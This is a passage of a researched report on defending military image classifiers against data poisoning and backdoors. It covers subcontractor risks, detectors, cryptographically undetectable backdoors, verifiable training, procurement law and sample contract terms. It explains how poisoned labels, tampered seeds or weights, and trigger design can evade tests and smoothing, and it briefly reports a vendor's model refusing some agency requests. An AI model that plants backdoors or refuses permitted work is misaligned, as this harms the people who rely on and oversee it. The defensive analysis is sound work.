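Shared subcontractors are a bigger threat to the proof, because they can invalidate a certificate of two without anyone noticing. Suppose three of the 12 suppliers send their photographs to the same labeling firm. A dishonest labeler there can corrupt three base models, enough to tie the 9–3 vote. If all 12 use that firm, the labeler controls the vote. Crowd platforms make such overlap easy to miss. Figure Eight's customers could stay anonymous to its workers, so a worker might have labeled photographs for several military suppliers without either the worker or the suppliers knowing.

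A buyer who knows about the overlap can account for it by counting how many base models each company or person can influence. A 9–3 vote is certified against a firm that works for two of the 12 suppliers, but may not be against one that works for three. The builder could also merge those three suppliers' deliveries into one part, which leaves ten models. Both methods require tracing the photographs and labels down to the lowest tier of subcontractors, and a public list of partners that ends in "and others" isn't detailed enough to do this.

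One firm can also own several suppliers. Cao and colleagues mention an attacker who uses a powerful computer to imitate many phones, and a hostile company could similarly register several subsidiaries. These count as separate suppliers in the proof, but the parent company can corrupt them all with a single decision.

Having too few suppliers is also a problem. A unanimous vote among three suppliers survives one corrupt supplier, but a unanimous vote between two is guaranteed to survive one only if the tie rule favors the original winner. Sequoia has a single prime contractor, so at that level no other supplier can outvote it if it is corrupt.

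NGA could in principle count the workers who label the images instead. If each label carried its worker's ID, a model builder could divide the workers into groups, as Cao and colleagues do with clients, and certify against a certain number of dishonest workers. This would work best when the images are trustworthy, because the builder could then use the label-flip method SS-DPA, which needs few labels for each base model. But Levine and Feizi distributed the labels evenly, and a real worker may label only ships for a month.

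Worker IDs don't reliably identify separate people on an open crowd platform, where one person may be able to open dozens of accounts. They are more reliable at a firm that checks its staff. Enabled Intelligence specializes in labeling for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense, so it presumably knows who its labelers are. The certificate would still depend on the company recording the IDs honestly, so it would protect NGA from a few bad employees but not from the company itself.

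### Who labels the test photographs?

Certified accuracy counts only correct outputs, so it also depends on who labels the test data. The Atlantic Council lists training data and testing data as separate parts of the AI supply chain, but one contract can cover both. NGA's public announcement explains what Sequoia's labels are for but does not identify who will label the test images, and the full request for proposals is on a classified website.

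Suppose the army tests its classifier on 1,000 photographs and finds a certified accuracy of 60% at an attack size of nine. If an untrusted firm labeled 80 of the test photographs, as many as 80 of the 600 successes might be false, and the true certified accuracy could be as low as 52%. If the firm labeled all 1,000, the true certified accuracy could be as low as zero.

The worst case is a subcontractor that puts the same false labels in both the training and test sets. If it labels photographs of striped tanks as buses in both sets, the army will count each triggered backdoor as a correct answer, so a better defense against poisoning would lower the test score.

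A supplier can also cheat without mislabeling anything, by choosing which photographs go into the test set. It could leave out striped tanks, or pick easy pictures on which the base models agree, so that the radii look larger than they would be in the field. The army would do better to take and label its own test photographs, with a separate count for each type of vehicle. That removes one way for a supplier to influence the result, and is much less work than preparing 50,000 training photographs. It doesn't reveal the trigger, though, because the army's photographers don't know to look for it.

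### Searching a delivery for poisoned samples

The army could also use a small set of trusted photographs to try to find poisoned samples in a delivery before training on it. Lin and colleagues present their method, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), as a certified detector of such samples. It is designed to counter attackers who supply data but can't interfere with training.

RPP relies on triggers being sturdy. A classifier that has learned to call striped tanks buses will usually still do so when the photograph is a little noisy, whereas its answer for an ordinary photograph tends to waver. The method has three steps:

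1. Train a preliminary model on the delivered data, including any poison.
2. Add random noise to a photograph several times, and average the largest change that the noise causes in any class's probability. This average is the photograph's score.
3. Compute the same score for a small set of clean photographs, and flag every delivered photograph that scores as low as the lowest few of them.

With 100 clean photographs and a target error rate of 5%, the cutoff is the sixth-lowest clean score. Lin and colleagues then derive a false-alarm rate of at most about 6%. In their tests, however, the rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and reached 31.2% on another dataset. This may be because the preliminary model was trained on the delivered photographs but not on the clean ones. Its predictions may be steadier on photographs it has seen, which would lower their scores and make unpoisoned ones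 look suspicious.

The detection guarantee has a more serious problem, because the theorem behind it, as printed, seems to have its implication backwards. Lin and colleagues' theorem states that RPP will flag a poisoned photograph if its trigger is larger than a certain size. If that held, RPP would catch large triggers such as a painted stripe and so complement the noise-based certificates, which cover only faint ones. But the noise argument limits only how much a small trigger can do. It can show that a trigger must be fairly large for the model's answer to stay steady under noise, but not that every large trigger produces a steady answer. A large pattern that noise wipes out would get a high score and pass as clean. The theorem excludes this case only by assuming an upper limit on the photograph's score, and the researchers estimate that limit with the detection cutoff itself. If this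 reading is right, RPP is an empirical filter, and the army should judge it by its test results.

Those results are good for simple triggers. The table shows some of them for CIFAR-10, first when the largest class had twice as many images as the smallest and then when it had 100 times as many. The last two rows cover attacks that Lin and colleagues designed to get past RPP.

| Attack | Poison found, 2 to 1 | False alarms, 2 to 1 | Poison found, 100 to 1 | False alarms, 100 to 1 |
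|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch (BadNets) | 96.7% | 3.2% | 100% | 9.2% |
| Geometric trigger (WaNet) | 90.6% | 8.8% | 70.3% | 24.9% |
| Correctly labeled poison (Sleeper Agent) | 93.8% | 24.7% | 59.2% | 3.8% |
| Faint patch, 10% of data poisoned | 92.0% | 12.4% | 71.0% | 22.8% |
| Patch, with a fifth of the poison correctly labeled | 81.5% | 13.1% | 61.8% | 16.9% |

Military data is likely to be imbalanced, like the data in the right-hand columns, with many photographs of trucks and few of missile launchers. Most of the 12 older detection methods in the comparison did worse on imbalanced data, because they look for photographs that stand out from the rest of their class, and these are harder to identify when the class has few examples.

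Even the best result leaves more poison than a small certificate covers. Suppose the subcontractor hides 400 photographs poisoned with a simple patch in its delivery of 4,000, and RPP works as well as in the first row of the table. It would miss about 13 of them, while the typical certificate covers only nine. It would also discard about 115 of the 3,600 clean photographs.

The army could compute a new certificate on the filtered photographs. For an image with a radius of 13 or more, it would prove that the poisoned photographs the filter missed did not determine the output. It would not prove that honest data would have led to the same output, because the model used to filter out some of the honest photographs was itself trained partly on poisoned ones.

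Lin and colleagues argue that faint triggers are impractical for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because the researchers had to poison 10% of the data to make one work. That is reasonable for an outsider, but the army's subcontractor supplies 8% of the photographs under contract, so nobody would find the size of its delivery suspicious.

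## What if the company that trains the model plants the backdoor?

Every certificate described so far assumes that the model builder sorted the photographs into parts by the agreed rule, trained each base model only on its own part, and reported the models' actual votes. The proofs don't cover a builder who departs from this procedure, and such a builder can plant a backdoor without poisoning any photographs.

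The table shows five things he could change, and which assumption behind Deep Partition Aggregation fails in each case.

| What the builder changes | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| The weights, after training | Each base model depends only on its own part of the data. |
| The architecture or other code | The output is the class with the most votes. |
| The order of the training samples | The samples in a part fully determine its base model. |
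| The random seeds | Nobody picked the seeds with a particular result in mind. |
| The reported votes | The radius comes from votes that the models really cast. |

Levine and Feizi's proof works for any fixed random seeds, including ones a malicious builder chose. If the builder found seeds that made the base models react to a trigger whatever data they were trained on, the certificate would still be valid. It would correctly guarantee that a few poisoned photographs had not changed the output, but only because training on honest data would have produced the same backdoor.

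A dishonest builder can also make the radius look better. If he gives all 50 base models the same backdoor, they all vote "bus" for a striped tank, and the radius is 25, compared with 3 when a data supplier planted the backdoor. A poisoned pre-trained model has the same effect.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible for the army to find such a backdoor by examining the finished model. In their setting, a dishonest builder delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, he can slightly alter any input to get the output he wants.

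A backdoor is defined as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The definition covers every efficient detection method, including those nobody has invented yet. The theorem's requirements depend on how much the examiner can see.

The result holds for every kind of classifier if the examiner can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. No efficient search will find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different outputs, and seeing some triggered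 inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. An examiner who could also read the weights might notice something odd about the classifier, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second result is stronger, because the backdoor stays undetectable even if the examiner has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other type, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden among many randomly connected ones.

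In this second setting, the builder uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. He can disclose those numbers afterwards, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones.

The theorem also limits certified defenses against evasion. If an efficient method could certify that honest networks of these types withstand small input changes, it could also detect backdoors, because it could not certify a backdoored network, where some small change to any input flips the output. The theorem rules out such a detector.

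An army's vehicle classifier would differ considerably from these networks. In the lattice-based type, the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the output layer learns from data, while an ordinary image classifier adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Anyone who learns of one triggered input can also trigger the backdoor on any other input.

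Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key to the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better. Their own construction fixes this weakness and extends to deep networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, and the remaining difference shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more.

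Unlike the backdoor in the striped-tank example, this one lets the builder use a key to make a large change to an input while hardly affecting the output. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network treated an altered picture of an ankle boot as more similar to the original than a picture of another boot. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such changes could cause false alarms or missed detections in sensitive systems.

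Their theorem requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, and later layers that don't magnify or shrink differences too much. Most image classifiers don't meet these conditions, so none of these theorems shows that a backdoor in the army's classifier would be undetectable to someone with the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other backdoor constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers, but the evidence that these backdoors are undetectable is weaker or purely experimental.

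### Why a data supplier has a harder time hiding

A supplier who can only poison the data has fewer options than one who also trains the model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't keep the rule for recognizing triggers cryptographically secret if that rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned samples.

To prove this, suppose the attacker uses labeled examples to teach the model a rule. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

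Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a cryptographic problem.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which the army wouldn't have before the first incident. The result also doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key. But once the army has collected enough examples of tanks the model misread, it could work out which marks cause the error if the backdoor came from poisoned labels. It has no such assurance if the builder planted the backdoor through the weights or the random numbers.

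### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for ways to remove backdoors that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them.

One of their methods works when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a purchased model predicts a truck's fuel consumption from ten measurements, and the army suspects that the builder corrupted the prediction for one particular truck. The army can estimate that prediction without asking the model about the truck at all:

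1. Choose two random sets of measurements that lie on a straight line with the truck's own.
2. Ask the model for its prediction at both points, and extend the line through the two answers to the truck.
3. Repeat this many times with new points and take the median.

The method draws the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. If the model is accurate on nearly all inputs, the builder can have corrupted only a small fraction of them, so a random point will rarely be a corrupted one, even if the builder knew in advance which truck the army would ask about.

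The method loses precision because extending a line magnifies small errors at the two points. To guarantee a prediction within a given tolerance, the basic version needs a model that is 20 × n times more precise on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. That factor is 200 for ten measurements and would be about 246,000 for a color photograph of 64 × 64 pixels. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the honest labels is harmless, and a version for curved (polynomial) relationships loses much more.

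Another method cleans an entire model instead of one prediction at a time. It works for simply structured functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

All of these methods require that the defender know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers closely follow a simple formula. Neither condition holds for photographs of vehicles. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

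The familiar remedy of adding random noise to the input and averaging the outputs, as smoothing defenses against triggers do, is also unreliable. A dishonest builder can corrupt the model's answers on every input near the one he is targeting, so the average is wrong too. Goldwasser and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that noise can neutralize a backdoor if the buyer knows how large a change the trigger makes. But a builder who knows the noise level can plan a trigger that makes a larger change.

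The other remedy is to train the delivered model a little further on trusted data. The 2022 paper proves that a builder can rewrite any network so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change when trained further by the usual method. An army would probably notice that its training had no effect, but it might miss a less extreme version that protected only the backdoor.

### Retraining the model

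The army can try to make sure that the training was honest instead of examining the finished model. The most direct way is for the army to train the model itself, using the delivered data and code. This takes little time for the classifiers in the published experiments, since a whole Deep Partition Aggregation ensemble trained in about three hours.

If the army then uses its own copy, the builder's weights and reported votes no longer matter. The army still has to trust or inspect the builder's code, because a hidden rule in the architecture would end up in the retrained model too. It should also choose the random seeds. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) give three ways to secure the randomness in a verified training run: the buyer supplies it, the builder proves that he drew it properly, or several parties, at least one of them honest, generate it together.

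Checking the code is easier when the buyer specifies the method and the provider contributes only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the case where the provider also contributes the expertise as "considerably harder to handle" and leave it open. An army that hires a contractor because it can't design a classifier itself faces this harder case.

A company may refuse to give the army its code but let an independent laboratory retrain the model under a confidentiality agreement. The army then has to trust the laboratory. Using two laboratories that don't work together would be safer, if their results can be compared.

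Retraining a large language model is expensive. The army could perhaps repeat the fine-tuning, but repeating the pre-training would require the original training text and a very large computing budget.

Checking a random sample is cheaper. After the builder delivers all 50 base models, the army could pick some at random and retrain only those. With honest training, 40 models would label the striped tank in the earlier example a tank and 6 would label it a bus, so the builder has to corrupt at least 17 models to change the result to "bus". If the army retrains five models, it has an 89% chance of picking at least one corrupted model. With ten, the chance is 99%. The builder must not know the selection in advance, and the army has to count the votes itself, which takes only a few lines of code.

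A single large model offers fewer places to check. The builder could save the model at regular intervals during training and record the data used in each interval, and the army could rerun a few of them. The saved models and data records are sometimes called a proof of training data. But a builder who wrote a backdoor directly into the weights might need to tamper with only one interval. If the army reruns ten of 100 intervals at random, it has a 10% chance of catching the tampering.

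### Why two honest training runs can differ

These spot checks require the army to reproduce the builder's result exactly, or very nearly. That is difficult even if the builder is honest, because computers round after each calculation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

For example, imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

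A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel. The order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version, and with some software it can vary between runs. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the result of the last one. After thousands of steps, two runs without tampering can produce clearly different weights, and the models may give different answers in close cases.

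The army therefore couldn't tell from a mismatch whether the builder had cheated or just used a different chip. The simplest solution is for the army to rerun the training on the same type of hardware, with the same software versions and with settings that fix the order of the additions. Otherwise it has to accept small differences, and a dishonest builder could hide small changes within them. Rerunning short intervals from a saved model helps because rounding differences have less time to grow, but a builder could still make a small change in every interval.

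Rounding differences can also undermine the certificates themselves, because fixed random seeds alone don't make training exactly reproducible.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can attest to the software they load by signing a digital fingerprint of it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A builder could train on such a machine with software that also records fingerprints of the data, the random seeds and the finished model. The army would check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the files it received.

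Because the chip performs ordinary training, it should add much less overhead than a cryptographic proof, and large models are less of an obstacle. But the army has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, and the machine may be in the builder's own data center. Attestation also shows only which code ran, so the signature is valid even if that code contains a backdoor.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

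A zero-knowledge proof lets a builder prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, such as the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the builder first commits to the dataset, which fixes its contents without revealing them. He then proves that the stated training procedure turns that dataset into the delivered model. The army doesn't need the builder's hardware or have to trust his honesty, but it still has to check that the committed data is what the suppliers delivered and that the builder couldn't choose the random seeds.

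According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it made a single prediction, because training takes much longer, every step depends on the previous one, and it often involves randomness. The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which the builder proves that a model was trained on a committed dataset and can later answer auditors' questions with further proofs. An army might use such a system to ask how many of the training photographs came from one supplier.

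*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the computational overhead of its own system and two earlier ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives figures for LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights.

| System | What the proof covers | Tested on | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | each training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes per step |
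| Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) | differentially private training | CIFAR-10 | on the order of 100 hours |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | each LoRA training step | passages of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | test results of a finished model | language models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the largest |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the training of an ensemble of 50 classifiers would take far too long. If each classifier trained for 200 passes over 1,000 photographs in batches of 125, the proofs for all 80,000 steps would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years on one machine. The builder could prove the 50 runs in parallel, but it would be much simpler to retrain all the models, which would take a few hours.

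Proving LoRA fine-tuning is closer to practical use. At 17 seconds per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second. This kind of proof doesn't cover the starting model, so a backdoor already in it would remain.

zkLLMPoT, the system that handles the largest models, proves how well a finished model performs on test texts. Despite its name, the proof doesn't cover the training steps, as Liang and colleagues state. The builder commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the builder can't tailor the model to the test. A backdoored model would still pass as long as none of the auditor's texts contained the trigger. The timings cover the main operations of the network, not a complete system.

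### What testing a finished model achieves

A buyer who gets only a finished model has to rely on tests. Starting in 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a program called TrojAI to develop such tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the program focused on finished models because many organizations buy them without seeing the training data.

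Research teams submitted detection software, and separate evaluation teams ran it on hidden models. These included image classifiers, language models, and systems that learn by trial and error. The evaluators planted backdoors in several ways, including by changing the weights directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to removing backdoors.

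The teams developed two main ways to detect a backdoor:

- Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's traces become too faint to find.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behavior. It requires much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

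Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took a lot of work. The program also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses like planted triggers, but a positive test result doesn't prove that the builder did anything wrong.

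The removal methods tested could reduce a backdoor's effect, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean. Reese and colleagues are even more pessimistic about large language models. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible triggers, which can include an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where the data and the model came from, filters during use and continuous monitoring.

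Published success rates for backdoor defenses also call for caution. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defenses from 2018 to 2025. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about a fifth on the full ImageNet dataset. Most evaluations used attacks with simple, visible patches as triggers and false labels on the poisoned examples. Researchers almost never tested a defense against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it, as a dishonest builder would if a customer announced its acceptance test.

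Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with 15 or 16 defenses (the paper gives both numbers), five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. How well a defense worked varied substantially with the setup, and good results on easy datasets didn't carry over to harder ones. Few papers reported how much time or memory a defense needs, so a buyer often can't tell whether the defense would be practical.

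### A vendor that can still change its model

A builder may also keep some influence over a model after delivery. This possibility came up in a 2026 dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. In March the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the designation followed Anthropic's insistence on contractual limits on how the government could use its models.

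The government argued in court that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by the company. It later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. Anthropic denied that it was a supply-chain risk and argued that the law required a finding of malicious intent, which the department had not made.

Courts have reached different results under the two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges also relied on evidence that the model had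 refused some requests at one agency and did not require hostile intent.

Varona (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

A data-poisoning certificate doesn't cover changes the company makes to the model later. It applies to one fixed set of trained models, and an update that changes their weights makes it void. To rule out such changes, a buyer would have to run the model on its own computers, accept updates only after checking them, and confirm that the files in use are still the ones it tested.

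## Could a military contract require a poisoning certificate?

US law already directs the Pentagon to write contract rules against data poisoning, but it doesn't require a certificate, and the rules don't appear to exist yet. A buyer could still require one in an individual contract. This could be useful for a small classifier if the contract also specified how to measure the size of the attack, who trains the model and who tests it.

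### What Section 1513 requires

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems the department acquires. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws, the framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The section doesn't define data poisoning, set a tolerable amount of tampering or name a defense.

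The covered technology includes the trained weights, the source code, the training methods, the data used in development and any software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. An army would need most of these to check a certificate. However, the framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, so a classifier that reads road signs may get lighter treatment than a large language model.

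The rules would bind any company that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. A subcontractor that labels photographs has its agreement with another company, so on a plain reading Section 1513 doesn't cover it directly. The Pentagon could extend the rules to subcontractors by requiring contractors to include them in their subcontracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a similar step the Pentagon took in October 2026, when it set standard contract language on politically neutral language models that also applies to subcontractors.

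The new rules would probably go into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to federal purchasing rules. The Secretary must fit them to each contractor's task and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

Section 1513 mentions a different kind of certification. Where feasible, the framework should extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how contractors protect sensitive government data. A contractor can pass that assessment and still deliver a classifier trained on poisoned photographs, because a dishonest labeler can poison them using authorized access.

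### Progress by December 2026

The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). In May, National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) described the framework as still under construction. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the framework, the update or a draft contract rule, though it may have sent Congress an update privately.

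Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must include standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", but the department can choose the tests. The department had to report to Congress on its existing practices by August 31, 2026. Section 1533 creates a team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

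CMMC is itself under revision. Crowell & Moring traces it to the NDAA for fiscal 2020 and notes that the Pentagon finished it only in autumn 2025. A year later, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials were reviewing contractors' comments on how to change it. *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*, Verna's blog post for the security vendor Akamai, adds that the Pentagon has suspended a requirement for outside assessors that was due to take effect on November 10, 2026. Contractors still have to assess themselves. If the Pentagon added a poisoning certificate to the program now, it might often have to rely on the contractor's own claim about the radius.

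Congress hadn't finished the next year's act either. The House passed its version on July 22, including a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considered floor action unlikely before December. Negotiations were still under way on November 28, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

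Two of the proposals could help indirectly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists a House plan for a team to clear the backlog of DFARS rule changes, which might speed up the change that Section 1513 calls for. Both chambers also want to give the government broader default rights to technical data and software. Those rights might let an army give a contractor's training code to an independent laboratory.

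Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that a separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. They would have to describe their supply-chain security and their measures against model tampering, and recertify the information every 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill covers companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill usually wouldn't cover a small labeling firm, and the companies it does cover would have to report their precautions but not prove that a model withstands an attack.

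### Guidance and European law

In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued an information sheet on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises organizations to verify where their training data came from and to run quality checks on it. This advice doesn't oblige a contractor to supply a certificate. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists voting ensembles such as Deep Partition Aggregation among the known ways to mitigate poisoning, but it is a reference work that nobody has to follow.

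Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't require a certificate, and the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Defense funding without a known deployment

Defense agencies have paid for some of the research on certificates. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported Levine and Feizi's work on Deep Partition Aggregation, and the Army Research Laboratory supported Rose and Oprea's work on backdoors. But there is no public sign that a military program has fielded a certified poisoning defense or tested one on its own data. TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' program on backdoors, concentrated on detecting them in finished models and removing them. An army that required a certificate today would have to rely mainly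 on results from tests on small images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

### A requirement for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose an army wants its driverless supply trucks to read road signs. It orders a classifier for 43 kinds of sign, and several suppliers provide about 39,000 training photographs. The German traffic-sign dataset is about this size, and Levine and Feizi certified half of its test images against 20 insertions or deletions. A contract based on that result could contain these terms:

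| Term | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Attack type | The certificate covers added and deleted training photographs, whatever they show and however they are labeled. It assumes no trigger in the photograph being classified. |
| Unit of count | Each added or deleted photograph counts as one and each altered one as two. A changed label counts as one if the hash function ignores labels. |
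| Certified accuracy | At least 50% at an attack size of 20, with a separate figure for each kind of sign. |
| Clean accuracy | At least 88%. |
| Test set | The army takes and labels 4,300 photographs, 100 of each sign, and keeps them from the contractor and its suppliers. |
| Training | The army, or a laboratory that it chooses, trains the final 50 base models with its own random seeds and counts the votes. |
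| Evidence | The contractor delivers the original photographs, a record of who supplied and labeled each one, the hash function, the training code and a list of software versions. |
| Renewal | The certificate lapses when any base model changes, and the army repeats the whole procedure. |

Levine and Feizi's ensemble had a clean accuracy of 89.20%, so a minimum of 88% would let the contractor's classifier fall only 1.2 percentage points below it. Without a minimum, the contractor could meet the certified-accuracy term with a classifier that misreads almost half of all signs.

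The army should run a trial before it sets the 50% minimum, because its certified share may be lower than Levine and Feizi's. Their test set had more photographs of the common signs, which are probably easier to certify, while the army's has the same number for every sign. Separate figures for each sign would show whether a rare sign has hardly any certified outputs, although each figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The margin for the whole test set is about 1.5 points, so a classifier that truly reaches 50% could score 49%. The contract should state whether the measured share or its lower bound has to meet the minimum.

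The army could also count batches instead of photographs. If each batch contained the 100 photographs from one collection trip, the builder could assign whole batches to parts, and a corrupt batch would change only one vote. A radius of 20 batches would then cover 2,000 photographs. But photographs from the same trip look alike, so the base models would train on less varied data and might become less accurate. The guarantee would also fail if a supplier could slip photographs into other people's batches. The same reasoning applies to counting suppliers, which would make sense if the army feared a dishonest company more than an outsider.

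If the army worries about stickers on stop signs, it needs a second certificate that holds when up to a stated number of pixels in the test photograph are changed. The army would have to find out by experiment what certified accuracy a contractor can reach. The contract would need different wording for a contractor who uses bagging, because the bagging certificate counts a replaced photograph as one change and has a small probability of error, which the contract should cap.

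Negotiations could stall over the evidence. According to the National Law Review article, the Pentagon's data-rights clauses fit model weights poorly, and it's unclear who owns a commercial model's weights after government-funded fine-tuning. The contract should therefore list each file and give the army the right to retrain from it. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 sets a precedent for the record-keeping. It requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

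Retraining can't show whether the contractor's record of suppliers is true, so the army would have to rely partly on legal penalties. According to the National Law Review article, a contractor who misrepresents the origin or quality of training data risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception.

### Is the certificate worth its cost?

A truck whose classifier is 89% accurate misreads about one sign in nine. With Levine and Feizi's label-flip variant, which assumes the images have not been tampered with, it would misread one in 34.

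The army could avoid some of these errors by running an ordinary classifier alongside the certified ensemble. The truck would accept a reading only if both gave the same answer and the radius for that photograph was at least 20. As long as no more than 20 training photographs were poisoned, every accepted reading would be the one an honestly trained ensemble would have given. An attacker who corrupted the ordinary classifier could cause disagreements but couldn't get a false reading accepted unless the honestly trained ensemble would have made the same mistake. But only about half of the photographs might qualify. An analyst at a desk could check the rest, but there would be no time for that in a truck approaching a junction.

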